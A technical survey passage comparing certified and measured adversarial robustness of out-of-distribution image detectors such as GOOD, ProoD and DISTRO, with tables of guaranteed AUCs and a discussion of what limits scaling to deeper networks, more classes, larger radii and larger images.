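| SVHN | 43.4 to 76.8 | 53.3 to 54.1 | undecided |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 70.6 to 93.6 | 58.3 to 59.7 | GOOD₈₀ |
| Smooth noise | 72.9 to 89.9 | 38.2 to 38.8 | GOOD₈₀ |

On SVHN, ProoD has the higher certified figure and GOOD₈₀ has the higher measured one, and neither comparison settles which detector is more robust. An attack that pushed GOOD₈₀ below 53.3% would show that ProoD is more robust, while a certified bound above 54.1% for GOOD₈₀ would show the opposite. If a transfer attack lowered the AAUC of the retrained GOOD₈₀ by about as much as it lowered that of the published one, the retrained detector's AAUC would be roughly 61%, still above ProoD's. The measured figures therefore favour GOOD₈₀ but don't prove that it is more robust. The 0.3-point difference on CIFAR-100 holds for the 1,000 test images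 but is well within the sampling error for CIFAR-100 as a whole.

Someone who expects few attacks would reasonably prefer ProoD, because it is the more accurate classifier and catches more unaltered CIFAR-100 images. For someone who expects many, the narrow range between its certified and measured robustness is a drawback. The attack that reduced ProoD's AUC on house numbers to 54.1% used real images, so raising that figure would require a different detector, not a better proof.

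The choice between ACET and GOOD₁₀₀ hardly matters on an easier task. With SVHN as the in-distribution data, CIFAR-100 as the outliers and a radius of 0.03, Bitterwolf and colleagues found an AAUC of 99.4% for ACET and a GAUC of 97.3% for GOOD₁₀₀. A guarantee is worth the two-point difference there. When they doubled the radius, ACET's AAUC fell to 90.4%, while GOOD₁₀₀ had an AAUC of 91.7% and a GAUC of 80.6%.

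### Do tighter verifiers close the gap?

IBP is the crudest way to bound a network, so a better verifier might raise the GAUC of detectors not trained for certification. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues tested this in *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021), using a method they call the functional Lagrangian.

Finding an outlier's highest confidence means maximising over the input x₀ and the outputs x₁, x₂, … of all the layers. The problem is hard because each layer's output must equal the result of applying that layer to the previous output. The method relaxes these equality constraints as follows.

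1. A cheaper method computes limits for every layer, and each xₖ may then take any value within its own limits.
2. Each broken equation incurs a penalty, λₖ(layerₖ(xₖ₋₁)) − λₖ(xₖ), where λₖ is a function that the verifier chooses. The penalty is zero when the equation holds, so the relaxed maximum can't be lower than the true one.
3. After regrouping, every xₖ appears in a term of its own. The verifier maximises each term separately and adds the results.
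4. Gradient descent adjusts the functions λₖ to make this sum as small as possible. Any choice of λₖ gives a valid bound, provided that the final evaluation of each term is exact or an upper limit.

Earlier methods of this type used linear functions for λₖ. Berrada and colleagues allow any function and prove that the best choice makes the bound exact when bounding an average over the network's output, such as the average confidence in one class. That choice is the rest of the network from layer k onwards, which is as hard to handle as the original problem, so they used linear functions in their outlier experiments.

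The two-neuron network from the account of IBP shows what even linear functions can do. Its logit gap is 5·ReLU(a₁) + 5·ReLU(a₂), where a₁ = x₁ − x₂ and a₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, and both inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6. IBP bounds the gap by 2, and its true maximum is 1. With λ(a) = θa₁ + θa₂, the sum of the separate maxima is

2 · max(1 − 0.2θ, 0.2θ) + 0.2θ.

The first part comes from the two neurons, which may now vary independently between −0.2 and 0.2. The second part is the maximum of θ(2x₁ − 1). At θ = 0 the total is 2, the IBP bound. The total reaches its minimum of 1.5 at θ = 2.5, which lowers the confidence bound from 0.881 to 0.818. If λ(a) is instead the function computed by the rest of the network, 5·ReLU(a₁) + 5·ReLU(a₂), the first part is zero and the total is 1, which gives the true maximum confidence of 0.731.

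Berrada and colleagues applied the method to networks with built-in randomness and bounded their average confidence. One was a Bayesian network, which draws its weights from a distribution. The others used dropout, randomly switching off neurons at test time. For such networks, the penalty uses the average of λₖ over a layer's random outputs. The comparison below is with ordinary bound propagation, a relative of IBP that also supplied the limits in step 1.

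| Network | Outliers | Radius | GAUC, bound propagation | GAUC, functional Lagrangian | AAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, 256 neurons | Letters | 0.01 | 55.4 | 65.0 | 86.9 |
| Bayesian, 256 neurons | Letters | 0.05 | 18.9 | 36.1 | 88.8 |
| LeNet, dropout | Letters | 0.01 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 71.6 |
| LeNet, dropout | Letters | 0.05 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 44.0 |
| VGG-16, dropout | CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 60.9 |
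| VGG-64, dropout | CIFAR-100 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 67.4 |

The tighter verifier turns several vacuous guarantees into real ones, but they remain far from the measured figures. For VGG-64, the largest network, 38 points remain unknown, and the verifier took about seven minutes per outlier. The radius, 0.001, is also a tenth of the one GOOD and ProoD use on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so the ball around such an image contains no other 8-bit image.

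Part of the remaining gap comes from the attack failing to find the worst perturbations. The AAUC of the Bayesian network rises from 86.9% at radius 0.01 to 88.8% at 0.05, but the worst-case AUC can't rise with the radius, since the larger ball contains the smaller one. The attack at 0.05 must therefore have missed points that the attack at 0.01 found, unless the network's randomness caused the increase.

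Berrada and colleagues got another improvement by assuming a weaker attacker, who can choose the distribution of the random noise added to an outlier but not the exact perturbation. Each pixel's noise must stay within 0.04 of zero, and the distribution must satisfy a limit on how often large values occur. For a small MNIST network, a bound that used only the range of the noise gave a GAUC of 5.4%. Adding an exponential term to λ to account for the limit on large values raised it to 23.2%.

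Training for certification narrowed the gap far more than either change. GOOD₁₀₀ has a gap of half a point between certified and measured robustness, at ten times VGG-64's radius and with plain IBP. Meinke and colleagues conclude that stronger verifiers would improve ProoD's certified results very little, and their figures confirm this for the four main outlier sets. For uniform noise, however, a verifier that could also bound the classifier might close much of the 60-point gap.

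### Is there a certified FPR95?

At the FPR95 threshold, the guarantees nearly disappear. Meinke and colleagues write that useful bounds on the false positive rate are beyond all current methods. In the paper that introduces DISTRO, Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed l∞ FPR95 of 72.45% for GOOD₈₀. The table shows the share of outliers that pass the threshold in Meinke and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

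| Detector | CIFAR-100: clean | Attacked | Guaranteed | Classrooms: clean | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₈₀ | 65.1 | 84.8 | 100.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 | 100.0 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 84.8 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 66.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| ProoD | 48.0 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | 83.9 | 87.2 | 87.5 | 76.7 | 84.7 | 85.3 |

The two papers evaluated GOOD₈₀ differently. Meinke and colleagues retrained it on OpenImages and report each outlier set separately. Franco and colleagues used the published model and averaged over eight sets, two of which are Gaussian and uniform noise. Noise is easy to certify. The published model's average confidence bound is only 12.3% on uniform noise, compared with 64.4% on CIFAR-100. If both noise sets were at 0%, the six image sets would have to average 96.6% to give 72.45% overall.

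Even that 0% would hold only narrowly. The published model's GAUC on uniform noise is 95.3%. If all the noise images had the same bound, 95.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs would score above it, just over the 95% that the threshold has to accept. With a slightly less confident model, the bounds would not guarantee the rejection of a single noise image. The 72.45% figure is therefore compatible with almost no guarantees on photographs.

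ProoD's discriminator is a partial exception to the claim that no method gives a useful bound. Its guaranteed false-positive rates are below 100% in most of the tests, and the lowest are on Restricted ImageNet, at 63.7% for cars and 65.2% for flowers. But it also lets through more than half of the unaltered car and flower images, so few people would want to use it.

The proof and the attack disagree most for GOOD₈₀. In the classroom test, the attack got 24.7% of the images past the threshold, while the proof could not rule out any of the images passing. An operator might accept a 24.7% failure rate, but the attack was run without a transfer step, so the true rate could be considerably higher. For ProoD, the attack got 98.7% of the classroom images past the threshold, so the true failure rate is at least that high.

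### Measured robustness in 2025 and 2026

Comparisons across papers are rough because outlier sets and attacks differ. In Franco and colleagues' 2023 tests on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.01, the average AAUC was 93.0% for the published ACET model, 83.2% for DISTRO and 78.1% for GOOD₈₀. The two noise sets raise these averages. Even Outlier Exposure averages 37.9%, although Meinke and colleagues had measured 15.2% or less for the same model on each of their four sets.

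At a radius of around 0.01, the best measured figures on CIFAR-10 are more than 20 points above the best certified ones. ROSS, the median-smoothing defence from May 2026, averages 81.0% at the slightly smaller radius of 2/255, under attacks that ignore the smoothing. The adversarially trained classifier that Meinke and colleagues tested had already reached between 75.3% and 85.7% at 0.01 using only its own confidence. The certified averages over Meinke and colleagues' four sets are 58.5% for the retrained GOOD₈₀ and 49.0% for ProoD. At 8/255 the gap is smaller, with 58.8% measured for ROSS and 48.7% certified for GOOD₈₀, because measured robustness falls faster as the radius grows.

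*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that small perturbations lower a classifier's confidence more on outliers than on in-distribution images. The paper's detector, PRO, uses this difference by taking a few gradient steps that reduce an input's score and keeping the lowest score it finds. With a CIFAR-10 classifier trained for robustness, PRO lowered the average FPR95 of GEN, an entropy-based score, from 42.9% to 19.8% and raised its AUC from 92.1% to 95.0%. With an ordinary classifier, a detector that compares each input's features with those of its nearest training images did slightly better on average. These results are for unaltered outliers, so they don't show how PRO behaves under attack.

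The score that PRO approximates would have a certificate built in. Let g be the original score and g\* its exact minimum over the ball of radius ε around an input. If an attacker moves an outlier z to a point z′ in its ball, then z also lies in the ball around z′, and the minimum there can't be higher than g(z):

g\*(z′) ≤ g(z)  for every z′ within ε of z.

No attack of that size could lift the outlier above its clean score. PRO lacks this guarantee because its gradient steps may miss the minimum, and an attacker could look for points where they do. Replacing the search with a proven lower bound on g\* would restore the guarantee, since a lower bound on g\*(z′) can't exceed g(z). But real photographs would then need high lower bounds to pass, so the network would have to be certifiably confident around in-distribution inputs, which GOOD and ProoD aren't designed to achieve. Chen and colleagues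 show that training against attacks on photographs helps with this on average. Assuming the classifier's top class is the correct one, if the average worst-case classification loss is below E, the average lowest confidence is above exp(−E).

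## What stops these certificates from scaling?

Most of the certified AUCs so far come from 32 × 32 pixel images, ten classes and a radius of 0.01. Beyond those settings, network depth and the number of classes limit IBP, while image size and computing time limit randomized smoothing. GOOD and ProoD also need many training outliers.

### Depth and memory

IBP's bounds widen with every layer, so GOOD's CIFAR-10 network has only eight layers. Bitterwolf and colleagues also left out the activation normalisation that deeper networks usually rely on. The network classifies 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, about five percentage points fewer than a ResNet-18. It takes up 135 MB, and Meinke and colleagues note that it uses more memory than a ResNet-50, which has 50 layers.

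Most of the memory goes into a single layer. After the last convolution, the network has 256 numbers at each of 16 × 16 positions, or 65,536 in all, and the next layer connects each number to 512 neurons. These connections account for 33.6 million of the network's 35.4 million weights. On 224 × 224 colour images, the usual size for ImageNet, the same design would need 1.6 billion weights in that layer, or more than 6 GB.

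ProoD's discriminator avoids this with average pooling, which replaces small blocks of neighbouring values with their mean. The CIFAR version has about 3.0 million weights, which account for its 11 MB. The Restricted ImageNet version has about 7.3 million, although its input contains 49 times as many pixel values. Pooling also suits IBP because the interval of an average is the average of the incoming intervals, so it is no wider than they are on average.

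Memory is therefore solvable, but accuracy is harder. GOOD has to classify images using only the few layers that work with IBP. ProoD uses a deep classifier to label images, but its guarantee can't exceed that of its discriminator, and Meinke and colleagues got no better guarantees from larger discriminators with up to eight layers.

### Number of classes

GOOD bounds the difference between every pair of logits, which takes 9,900 bounds per outlier for CIFAR-100. Each bound combines the 512 neurons of the last hidden layer, so together they take only about 5 million multiplications, compared with about 570 million for one pass through the rest of the network. With 1,000 classes, the bounds would take about 510 million multiplications, roughly doubling the computation in a pass.

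Training is the more likely obstacle. GOOD's loss depends on the largest upper bound on the difference between any two class logits, so one loose bound among CIFAR-100's 9,900 ordered class pairs keeps the loss high. Meinke and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with GOOD's code, and their accuracy stayed below 25%. However, they used the CIFAR-10 settings, so a slower training schedule might still work.

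ProoD needs one bound per outlier, and its formula hardly depends on the number of classes. Let u be the discriminator's bound for an outlier and d its output for a real photograph. The photograph ranks above the outlier's certified confidence if the classifier gives its chosen label a probability of more than

1/K + (1 − 1/K) · u/d.

For u = 0.83 and d = 0.95, the probability needed is 89% with ten classes and 87% with either a hundred or a thousand, but classifiers differ in how often they are that certain. On CIFAR-100 the classifier is right only 77% of the time, and the selection rule also chose a larger bias shift, which raises the probability needed.

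With SVHN as the outliers, switching the in-distribution data from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 lowers the GAUC of the discriminator alone by 7.4 points and that of the full ProoD detector by 33.6 points. Most of ProoD's loss therefore comes from the classifier's uncertainty and the shift.

In a second example, Franco and colleagues retrained the methods with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. DISTRO had an average l∞ GAUC of 29.7%, compared with 37.7% for ProoD. DISTRO uses ProoD's discriminator, so the denoiser must have lowered the guarantee eight points by making the classifier less confident on real photographs. Accuracy barely changed, at 77.73% compared with 77.77%.

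The high-resolution results don't test this limit, since Restricted ImageNet has only nine classes.

### Radius

A radius of 0.01 is about 2.5 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. At 8/255, about three times that radius, ProoD's guarantees for CIFAR-10 are roughly 6 to 8 points lower than at 0.01 on the four main outlier sets. Meinke and colleagues found that the guarantees usually fell more for GOOD₈₀ and for the discriminator alone.

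| Outliers | GOOD₈₀, GAUC at 0.01 | GOOD₈₀, GAUC at 8/255 | Discriminator, GAUC at 0.01 | Discriminator, GAUC at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 57.1 | 44.1 |
| SVHN | 43.4 | 38.6 | 65.6 | 52.5 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 70.6 | 57.6 | 71.5 | 56.3 |
| Smooth noise | 72.9 | 61.1 | 49.7 | 34.9 |

The bounds also become looser outside the ball used in training. On SVHN, the discriminator's AUC under attack exceeds its guaranteed AUC by 0.8 points at radius 0.01 and by 4.6 points at 8/255. A tighter verifier could recover at most those 4.6 points, so most of the 13-point drop is a real loss of robustness.

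Certified training is still more robust at larger radii than training on attacked outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models at a radius of 0.01 and tested them at 0.03. The table compares the measured AUC of ACET, which has no certificate, with the guaranteed AUC of GOOD₁₀₀.

| Outliers | ACET, attacked at 0.01 | ACET, attacked at 0.03 | GOOD₁₀₀, GAUC at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
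| CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
| SVHN | 88.0 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 91.2 | 47.7 | 52.2 |

At the larger radius, GOOD₁₀₀'s guaranteed AUC is higher than ACET's measured AUC on all three sets, although the difference on SVHN is within sampling error. The tradeoff is a lower clean AUC on these sets, at 70% to 76% for GOOD₁₀₀ compared with 91% to 98% for ACET.

IBP can handle larger radii when the outliers look very different from the in-distribution data, as GOOD's results on SVHN and MNIST showed. On MNIST, where the training radius was 0.3, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to reduce the weight of the outlier term because higher weights made training unstable. The MNIST guarantee also weakens quickly beyond that radius. The GAUC of GOOD₁₀₀ on clothing images falls from 78.0% at 0.3 to 48.8% at 0.4.

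### Image size

To certify an l∞ ball of radius ε, randomized smoothing has to cover an l2 ball of radius ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values. At ε = 0.01 and DISTRO's noise level of σ = 0.12, the l2 radius for CIFAR images is 4.6 standard deviations, which is already too large for a useful bound. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the radius is 3.9, or 32 standard deviations.

The next table gives the noise level at which the confidence of an outlier with a smoothed confidence of 0.15 provably stays below 0.5 throughout the l∞ ball.

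| Image | l∞ radius | l2 radius needed | Noise level σ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 32 × 32 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR, 32 × 32 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.68 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 0.01 | 3.88 | 3.74 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 8/255 | 12.2 | 11.7 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 3.74 drowns the picture.

Covering the l∞ ball with a much larger sphere does not loosen the bound if the proof uses only the smoothed score. The worst attack moves every pixel by ε in the same direction, which takes it to a corner of the l∞ ball at distance ε√d. The proof must allow for a score function that changes across a plane perpendicular to this attack, and the smoothing bound is exact for that function.

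Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help either. Take any noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and a detector that accepts an image when its average brightness is above a threshold. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of s/√d, while the attack shifts the average by ε. If the threshold is halfway between the averages before and after the attack, Chebyshev's inequality implies that the outlier's smoothed score is at most 4s²/(dε²) before the attack and at least one minus that amount after it. For a 224 × 224 image with s = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the score can rise from at most 0.07 to at least 0.93. Avoiding this requires s to grow in proportion to ε√d.

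A proof that used more than the smoothed score, such as the network's weights, could rule out this detector. IBP uses the weights, and its guarantees are better on Restricted ImageNet than on CIFAR.

IBP has difficulty with l2 balls. An l2 perturbation of size 0.5 can change a single pixel by 0.5, so the smallest box around the ball lets every pixel change by 0.5 at once. The first layer has a better bound, since a neuron can change by at most 0.5 times the Euclidean length of its weight vector. After that, IBP treats the neurons as independent, and the bounds widen as usual. Meinke and colleagues write that ProoD's architecture could handle other threat models, but only with a method other than IBP.

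### Computing time

Computing an IBP bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, while Franco and colleagues needed 10,000 passes per image for DISTRO's l2 figures. They scored 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and eight sets of 1,000 outliers, which adds up to 180 million passes for one detector at one noise level.

Carlini and colleagues measured a speed of 825 CIFAR images per second on one graphics card, using a diffusion model with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. At that speed, DISTRO's 180 million passes would take two and a half days. Processing the 10,000 test photographs alone would take two weeks with 100,000 copies per image, the number Carlini and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

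Certification on ImageNet takes much more compute. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, and together they take 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Certifying one photograph with 10,000 copies takes about four hours if that is the time for each image, or about eight minutes if it is the time for a whole batch. The evaluation covered 1,000 of the 50,000 test photographs.

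IBP shifts the extra computation to training. On Restricted ImageNet, Meinke and colleagues trained the discriminator for 44 hours on one graphics card and each classifier for about 15 hours on four cards. Training classifiers for all seven bias shifts takes about 420 card-hours. This training is done once, whereas a smoothed detector has to process many noisy copies of every image it checks.

### Training outliers

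GOOD took its training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators later withdrew because of its offensive class labels. Meinke and colleagues encouraged others to use their OpenImages results for comparison, but also published results with the old dataset. The table compares the two versions of ProoD for CIFAR-10, both with a bias shift of 3.

| Outliers | Clean AUC, Tiny Images | Clean AUC, OpenImages | GAUC, Tiny Images | GAUC, OpenImages |
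|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 96.0 | 89.8 | 41.9 | 46.1 |
| SVHN | 99.5 | 98.3 | 48.8 | 53.3 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 99.6 | 100.0 | 47.6 | 58.3 |
| Smooth noise | 99.7 | 99.9 | 55.8 | 38.2 |

Changing the training outliers moves the GAUC by 4 to 18 points, and not always in the same direction. Across five runs with Tiny Images, the standard deviation of the GAUC was 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.9 on smooth noise, so the differences on those two sets are unlikely to be due to chance. An operator can't predict from the training outliers alone which kinds of outliers will get the better guarantee.

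The clean AUC on CIFAR-100 drops by 6.2 points when the outliers come from OpenImages instead of Tiny Images. Outlier Exposure drops by 5.0 points, from 96.1% to 91.1%. The Tiny Images outliers probably still included pictures similar to those in CIFAR-100, so the older results likely overstate how well these detectors separate CIFAR-10 from unfamiliar near outliers.

Tiny Images still affects later work despite its withdrawal. Franco and colleagues used published models in their main comparison, and the accuracies they report for GOOD and ProoD match the versions trained on Tiny Images. When they retrained ProoD with only 50,000 OpenImages pictures, its average l∞ GAUC was 63.4%, against 59.6% for the published model. The two models also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a good guarantee doesn't need millions of outliers. GOOD's poor guarantee on handwritten letters shows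 that the choice of pictures matters more than their number.

### Limiting the slope instead

Another route to a certificate is to build a network that can't change quickly. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs at two inputs never differ by more than the Euclidean distance between the inputs:

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ ‖a − b‖.

A network has this property if no weight matrix lengthens any vector, because a ReLU never increases differences and a chain of such steps can't either. If f is the detection score, the certificate for an outlier z in an l2 ball of radius r is simply f(z) + r, and the guaranteed AUC is

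GAUC = P( f(x) > f(z) + r ).

Certifying with a Lipschitz bound takes one ordinary forward pass per image, with no intervals or noise. Depth doesn't loosen this bound as it does IBP's. For example, the eight 45-degree rotations that made IBP's box sixteen times too wide preserve the length of every vector, so their Lipschitz bound is exact.

Béthune and colleagues (2023) built a detector of this type in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. A one-class detector learns from in-distribution data alone, so it needs no training outliers. Their score approximates the distance from an input to the edge of the region that the training data occupy, with opposite signs inside and outside. The guaranteed figure, which they call the certified AUROC, takes no more computation than an ordinary AUROC.

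This approach needs a larger score gap for larger images. To cover an l∞ ball of radius 0.01, a real photograph must score at least 0.55 higher than the outlier on CIFAR images and 3.9 higher on 224 × 224 images. The limit on the network's slope also applies everywhere, including between a photograph and a similar-looking outlier, so the network can't separate the two sharply.

Randomized smoothing also produces a Lipschitz function, since σ·Φ⁻¹(H) is 1-Lipschitz for any smoothed score H. It doesn't restrict the network's weights, but it requires running the network on noisy copies of each input.

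### Certified training and large models

GOOD and ProoD train directly on the IBP bound, while the best current methods for certifying class labels mix the IBP loss with a loss on attacked images. Such a mixture might help ProoD's discriminator by giving up some tightness for better detection, since its main weakness is poor detection, not loose bounds. The proof would then need a separate verifier, which could still be slow even with only one output to bound. Berrada and colleagues' verifier took about seven minutes per outlier on their largest network. At that rate, 1,000 outliers would take almost five days.

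Smoothing with diffusion models has scaled furthest on large images. Carlini and colleagues certified class labels on 1,000-class ImageNet using a diffusion model and a classifier, neither trained for the purpose. The table compares their clean accuracy with that of Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained networks. The last two columns give the largest l2 radius that 10,000 unanimous noisy copies can certify and the radius of the l∞ ball that fits inside that l2 ball.

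| σ | Clean accuracy, noise-trained | Clean accuracy, diffusion denoiser | Largest l2 radius | Largest l∞ radius covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 82.8% | 0.80 | 0.5/255 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 77.1% | 1.60 | 1.1/255 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 60.0% | 3.20 | 2.1/255 |

The denoiser raises clean accuracy by 16 to 20 points. But even at σ = 1.0, no photograph could get a certificate covering the l∞ ball of radius 0.01 (2.55/255) used for GOOD and ProoD. The certified accuracy of 71.1% is for an l2 radius of 0.5, which covers l∞ changes of at most a third of one brightness step.

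For l2 attacks, the same models could provide useful bounds on outliers. With σ = 0.5, an outlier whose smoothed confidence is 0.05 provably stays below 0.26 within an l2 radius of 0.5. But outliers may not get such low scores. Carlini and colleagues suspect that at high noise the diffusion model adds content from another class, which misleads the classifier. A denoiser trained on ImageNet might likewise turn a noisy outlier into something that looks like an ImageNet photograph. Franco and colleagues saw no such effect with one denoising step on CIFAR, where clean AUC changed by less than one point.

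Larger models don't seem to handle the noise better. Belousov and colleagues added heavy noise to clean photographs, denoised them, and tested three sizes of DINOv2 on the results. The similarity column compares the model's features, its internal description of an image, before and after this treatment. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction.

| DINOv2 version | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, noised and denoised | Similarity of features |
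|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 94.9% | 80.6% | 0.60 |
| Base | 97.0% | 82.4% | 0.55 |
| Large | 97.5% | 83.5% | 0.53 |

All three lose about 14 points. The change in the features is a particular concern for detectors that compare an image's features with those of training images, since real photographs would also move away from their stored neighbours. An operator could recompute the stored features from images that have been noised and then denoised, but the loss in accuracy suggests that some information is gone. Belousov and colleagues measured resistance to attacks but didn't compute certificates or test outlier detection.

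ProoD's formula could certify a detector built on a large model with less computation, because it needs no IBP bounds for the large model itself. The owner would add a discriminator of about 28 MB. The formula requires only that the classifier output probabilities. A vision-language model compares an image with text descriptions of the classes, and a softmax can turn its similarity scores into probabilities. Meinke and colleagues tested the formula only with ResNets. The guarantee would be weak if the large model spread its probability over many similar descriptions, because an in-distribution photograph must get a confident label to rank above the upper bound on an outlier's confidence.
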